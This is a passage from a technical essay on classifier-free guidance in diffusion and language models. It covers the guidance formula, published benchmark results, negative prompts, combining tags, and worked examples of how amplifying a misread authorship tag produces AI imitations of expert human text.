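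In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), how far models changed their answers correlated at only 0.03 with a source's reliability, compared with 0.07 for its popularity. Bigger and newer models were better at recognizing true claims but no better at favouring reliable sources, so size doesn't appear to solve the problem. When the prompt asked models to rate each source first, their changes correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings but at only 0.09 with actual reliability, so much of the failure in that setting came from misjudging the sources.

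These experiments support building a tag's reliability into the training data, as Hubinger and colleagues propose, rather than explaining it in the prompt. But a label can influence a model even without a record of accuracy. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) found that models gave more weight to answers attributed to human experts than to those attributed to other language models. The researchers had assigned right and wrong answers to the labels at random, so the human label was not a sign of accuracy.

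## Guidance: amplifying the effect of a tag

A tag can push a model's output in the right direction, but the text below it may outweigh its effect, especially after a page of prose that doesn't match the tag. Guidance strengthens the tag's effect without retraining. At every step, the model makes two predictions, one with the tag and one without it, and the sampling program amplifies the difference between them.

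### The formula and its origin in image generation

Early guidance for image generators needed a separate classifier to judge whether an unfinished picture matched its label. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, removed the classifier. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a tag c given a text or picture x is proportional to p(x | c) / p(x), and a generator can supply both terms itself. A high ratio means that x is more typical of the tagged examples than of the data in general. Guidance raises this ratio to a power w:

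guided probability ∝ p(x) · (p(x | c) / p(x))^w

At w = 0 the tag has no effect, and at w = 1 the formula gives p(x | c), which is ordinary sampling. Above 1, it exaggerates whatever the tag changes. At w = 1.2, the guided log-probability is 1.2 times the tagged one minus 0.2 times the untagged one, much like the chess model Allie's token for a rating of 3500. (Papers count w from different starting points. Here w = 1 always means ordinary sampling.)

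One network can make both predictions if it sometimes trains without the tag. Ho and Salimans replaced the tag with a blank in a random share of the training examples. Shares of 10% and 20% worked about equally well, and 50% worked worse.

They measured the results in two ways. The FID score measures how far a set of generated pictures is from a set of real ones, so lower is better. The Inception score is high when a classifier can easily tell what each picture shows. These are the scores for pictures of 128 by 128 pixels:

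| w | FID | Inception score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 1.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 2 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 5 | 21.53 | 421 |

A little guidance improved both scores. More guidance made the pictures easier to recognize, but also less varied and so less like the real collection. Strongly guided pictures also had oversaturated colours.

The second prediction roughly doubles the computation. With 256 drawing steps, the model did better than one that used a classifier. With 128 steps, which makes the two models' computation comparable, it did slightly worse (an FID of 3.02 against 2.97).

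### Results with language models

*Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) applied the formula to each next token. Language models need no special training for this, because leaving out the prompt gives the untagged prediction. For the prompt "The dragon flew over Paris, France", guidance favoured words about dragons and Paris over words such as "Queensland" and "1913".

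On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters improved from 73.6% to 81.3% at w = 1.5. PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, scored 77.9%. The results across the nine tests are more mixed than Sanchez and colleagues' description of consistent gains on all but two. All four LLaMA models also got worse on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and on TriviaQA, a quiz. Guidance favours answers that depend on the prompt, which may not help a model recall a fact.

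The table shows how the success rate on programming problems changes as w rises for CodeGen-350M, a small code model. It gives rates for one attempt per problem and for a hundred attempts, where a problem counts as solved if at least one program works.

| w | One attempt | A hundred attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0% | 22.0% |
| 1.1 | 11.8% | 20.1% |
| 1.5 | 10.9% | 18.3% |
| 2 | 8.6% | 17.6% |

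Even mild guidance lowered the success rate over a hundred attempts. The model occasionally solved some hard problems without guidance but never solved them with it. Guidance can remove rare successes while improving the typical result, so it may not suit a user who hopes to find one brilliant text among many samples. On arithmetic problems with written reasoning, strong guidance kept the answers in the right format but made more of them wrong.

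The computation that guidance requires might be better used on a larger model. Sanchez and colleagues compared guided models with unguided ones twice the size. They found no significant difference on five of the nine tests, while the guided models did better on two and the larger models did better on the other two.

*Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that few developers of large language models use guidance when generating text, and applies it to reinforcement learning instead. *Projected Autoregression* (2026) describes an experimental language model that predicts continuous vectors before turning them into words. The model worked best with w between 1.5 and 3, and higher values made its drafts more coherent but less varied.

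### Amplifying a misread tag

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a user adds a tag requesting expert human text. Without the tag, the model would write expert human text 1% of the time, an AI's imitation of it 4% of the time and ordinary text 95% of the time. With the tag, these shares become 5%, 30% and 65%. The tag makes expert human text five times as likely, but it makes the imitation 7.5 times as likely.

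At w = 3, the formula gives these weights:

- Expert human text: 0.01 × (0.05 / 0.01)³ = 1.25
- AI imitation: 0.04 × (0.30 / 0.04)³ ≈ 16.9
- Ordinary text: 0.95 × (0.65 / 0.95)³ ≈ 0.30

Dividing each by their sum gives about 7%, 92% and 2%. Guidance has almost eliminated ordinary text, but it has also amplified the association the model learned for the tag, including its error. That association may even match the training data, if many documents with this tag are mislabelled AI texts.

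Compare a tag that is equally weak but correct, so that the shares with the tag are 5% expert human text, 2% imitation and 93% ordinary text:

| w | Misread tag: expert human | Misread tag: AI imitation | Correct tag: expert human | Correct tag: AI imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 30% | 5% | 2% |
| 2 | 8% | 76% | 21% | 1% |
| 3 | 7% | 92% | 58% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 3% | 97% | 97% | almost none |

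With ordinary sampling, both tags produce expert human text 5% of the time. With guidance, the correct tag produces it reliably. With the misread tag, the share of expert human text rises to at most about 8.5%, then falls as guidance increases. The tags differ because the kind of text with the highest ratio p(x | c) / p(x) dominates as w grows.

### Steering away from a tag

The starting point of the formula doesn't have to be the untagged prediction. Replacing p(x) with p(x | c′), where c′ is a tag the user wants to avoid, gives a negative prompt:

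guided probability ∝ p(x | c′) · (p(x | c) / p(x | c′))^w

Sanchez and colleagues tried this with a chatbot, GPT4All. The positive prompt specified a style of response, such as a sad one, and the negative prompt was the chatbot's default instruction. At w = 3, people judged that the guided answer followed the instruction better in 75% of comparisons, and it stayed just as relevant to the user's question. Relevance began to fall at w = 4.

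A negative prompt could correct the misread tag in the example. Suppose a tag for expert AI text would give 0.5% expert human text, 60% imitation and 39.5% ordinary text. Steering away from this tag and towards the human one at w = 3 would then produce expert human text 73% of the time and imitation only 1% of the time. The contrast between the tags contains information that the human tag alone lacks. But the result depends heavily on the small share of expert human text under the AI tag. If that share were 2% instead of 0.5%, and ordinary text were 38%, the 73% would fall to 14%.

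*Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic* (2023) steers GPT-2 XL away from AI-sounding text by giving a classifier that detects AI writing a weight of −4. The model may learn nothing about human writing and merely find text that the detector misjudges. Ho and Salimans had the same worry about classifiers for images, since following a classifier's signals resembles a deliberate attack on it.

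Image generators rely on negative prompts because they handle the word "without" badly. According to *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2024), Stable Diffusion almost always draws a moustache when asked for a nineteenth-century gentleman without one. Choosing a negative prompt takes trial and error. In an example from *Improving image synthesis with diffusion-negative sampling* (2024), a user who wanted a cat and a dog eventually had to exclude "brown" and "ugly", and the same negative prompt may work with one random starting point and fail with another. *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (2024) warns that a negative prompt applied too early can distort the whole picture, and recommends adding it midway. *Dynamic Negative Guidance* weakens the negative prompt whenever the unwanted feature is already unlikely.

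### Two tags with separate weights

For several tags, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*, add up the change that each tag makes, with a weight for each. In terms of probabilities, two tags a and b give

p(x) · (p(x | a) / p(x))^w₁ · (p(x | b) / p(x))^w₂

When both weights are 1, this is the recombination formula, and it relies on the same assumption that the tags are independent given the text. Liu and colleagues trained a model on scenes labelled with the position of one object, then asked it for scenes with objects at three given positions. Its accuracy was 24% higher than that of the best alternative.

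Gaudi and colleagues combined single-tag predictions to generate coloured digits. The requested pair appeared 98% of the time when all pairings had been equally common in training, but only 86% of the time when some were rarer, even though the training data still included every pairing. Requesting both tags directly still worked in the second case.

Adding predictions also fails for a reason unrelated to the training data. A diffusion model makes a separate prediction at each noise level. Du, Durkan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* that multiplying two distributions and then adding noise gives a different result from adding noise to each and then multiplying, so the sampler follows the wrong path even if both predictions are perfect. Du and colleagues improved the results by taking several corrective steps at each noise level.

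If either tag gives a text zero probability, the combined formula does too, whatever the weights, and a better sampler can't change that. *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* reports an experiment in which every training picture contained one object. Combining the predictions for several object positions, with p(x) as the starting point, often produced pictures with no objects.

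Suppose the earlier predictor for the authorship table, which puts 0.1% on each wrong type of text, also puts 0.1% on gibberish under every tag. With both weights at 1, the formula produces superhuman text by a human 12.5% of the time and gibberish equally often. Raising both weights to 2 increases each share to 48%. The quality tag makes ordinary human text much less likely, and the author tag does the same to superhuman AI text, so the higher weights nearly eliminate both. Neither tag changes the tiny probabilities of the requested text and the gibberish, so these two make up almost all of the output.

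Developers can block such output. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) adds a threshold to guidance that excludes tokens that are very unlikely under the ordinary prompt, and finds that this works well in practice. But in this example, a similar threshold on whole texts would exclude the requested text as well as the gibberish.

### What a guided model samples from

In diffusion models, guidance only roughly samples from the sharpened version of the tagged distribution that the formula describes, because of the same problem with noise. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, work out a case where the untagged data follow a bell curve with a variance of 2 and the tagged data follow one with a variance of 1. At w = 3, the formula gives a sharpened curve with a variance of 0.5. Two standard samplers both produce a narrower curve, with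 a variance of 0.39 for the one that adds fresh noise at each step and 0.25 for the one that doesn't.

Bradley and Nakkiran prove that, in the limit of very small steps, the first sampler alternates between removing noise, as ordinary tagged sampling would, and nudging the picture towards a sharpened version of the noisy distribution. They also suggest that guidance often improves quality because it can keep samples in regions where the model has plenty of data and makes accurate predictions. That benefit doesn't extend to an empty cell, where the model has no data.

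*What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry et al., 2024) examines two classes that don't overlap. Guided samples move to the edge of the requested class, on the side farthest from the other class, even though every example of a class has the same ratio p(x | c) / p(x) and sharpening should therefore change nothing. If one class covers the numbers from 1 to 2 and the other those from −2 to −1, strong guidance towards the first puts nearly all the samples close to 2.

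On the way there, the samples pass the edge into a region where the model has seen little data, then come back. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that, however small the limit on the model's average error, there are cases in which strong enough guidance prevents the return, and the samples end up outside the range of the training data. They recommend the strongest guidance that still keeps the final samples within the range of the data.

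An ordinary language model adds no noise, but it chooses one token at a time. Suppose a text opens with word A or word B, each half the time, with or without a tag. After A, the tag raises the probability of a desired second word from 10% to 50%. After B, it changes nothing. Applied to whole texts at w = 3, the formula would open with A 93% of the time, because the tag makes the desired word more likely only after A. Applied token by token, it would open with A only half the time. *Progress by Pieces* (2025), which uses token-by-token guidance for images, also cautions that it is generally incorrect to interpret guidance as simple sharpening.

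Text diffusion models start from masked text and fill in the words over several steps. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) derives the same formula for each step and trains one network with the tag randomly removed, as Ho and Salimans did. But applying guidance exactly to a whole sequence is similarly difficult because it can require a sum over every possible sequence, as *Simple Guidance Mechanisms for Discrete Diffusion Models* (2024) explains for guidance with a classifier. That paper's method therefore treats each token separately.

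*What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (He, Rojas and Tao, 2025) solves the smallest cases, assuming a perfect model. With a single token, samples follow the formula exactly. Guidance favours tokens that only the requested class produces and suppresses those it shares with other classes, eventually to zero as guidance gets stronger. With two tokens, the samples no longer follow the formula.

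For a "human" tag, the shared part includes most competent prose, since people and AI systems both write it. Strong guidance would favour what only humans write, such as typing errors and childhood memories. This could produce a caricature of a human author, much like GPT-6 Astra's misplaced "thees" and "thous" in period prose. The tag also wouldn't favour superhuman quality, because that is evidence of an AI author in the authorship table.

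### Checking a tag before amplifying it

Developers can test whether a tag shifts the model toward the right text, but too weakly. They collect real examples of the text they want and of what the model is most likely to produce instead, such as an AI's imitations. They then compute log p(x | c) − log p(x) for each example x, where c is the tag. If the wanted text scores highest, moderate guidance should help. If the imitations score higher, developers need better labels or a negative prompt, because a larger guidance weight w will only produce more imitations.

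A high value doesn't show that the model can write the text, and guidance can't supply a missing skill, such as the ability to calculate ahead that Allie lacked. Developers can't run the test for "human, superhuman quality" because they have no real example from which to compute the difference.
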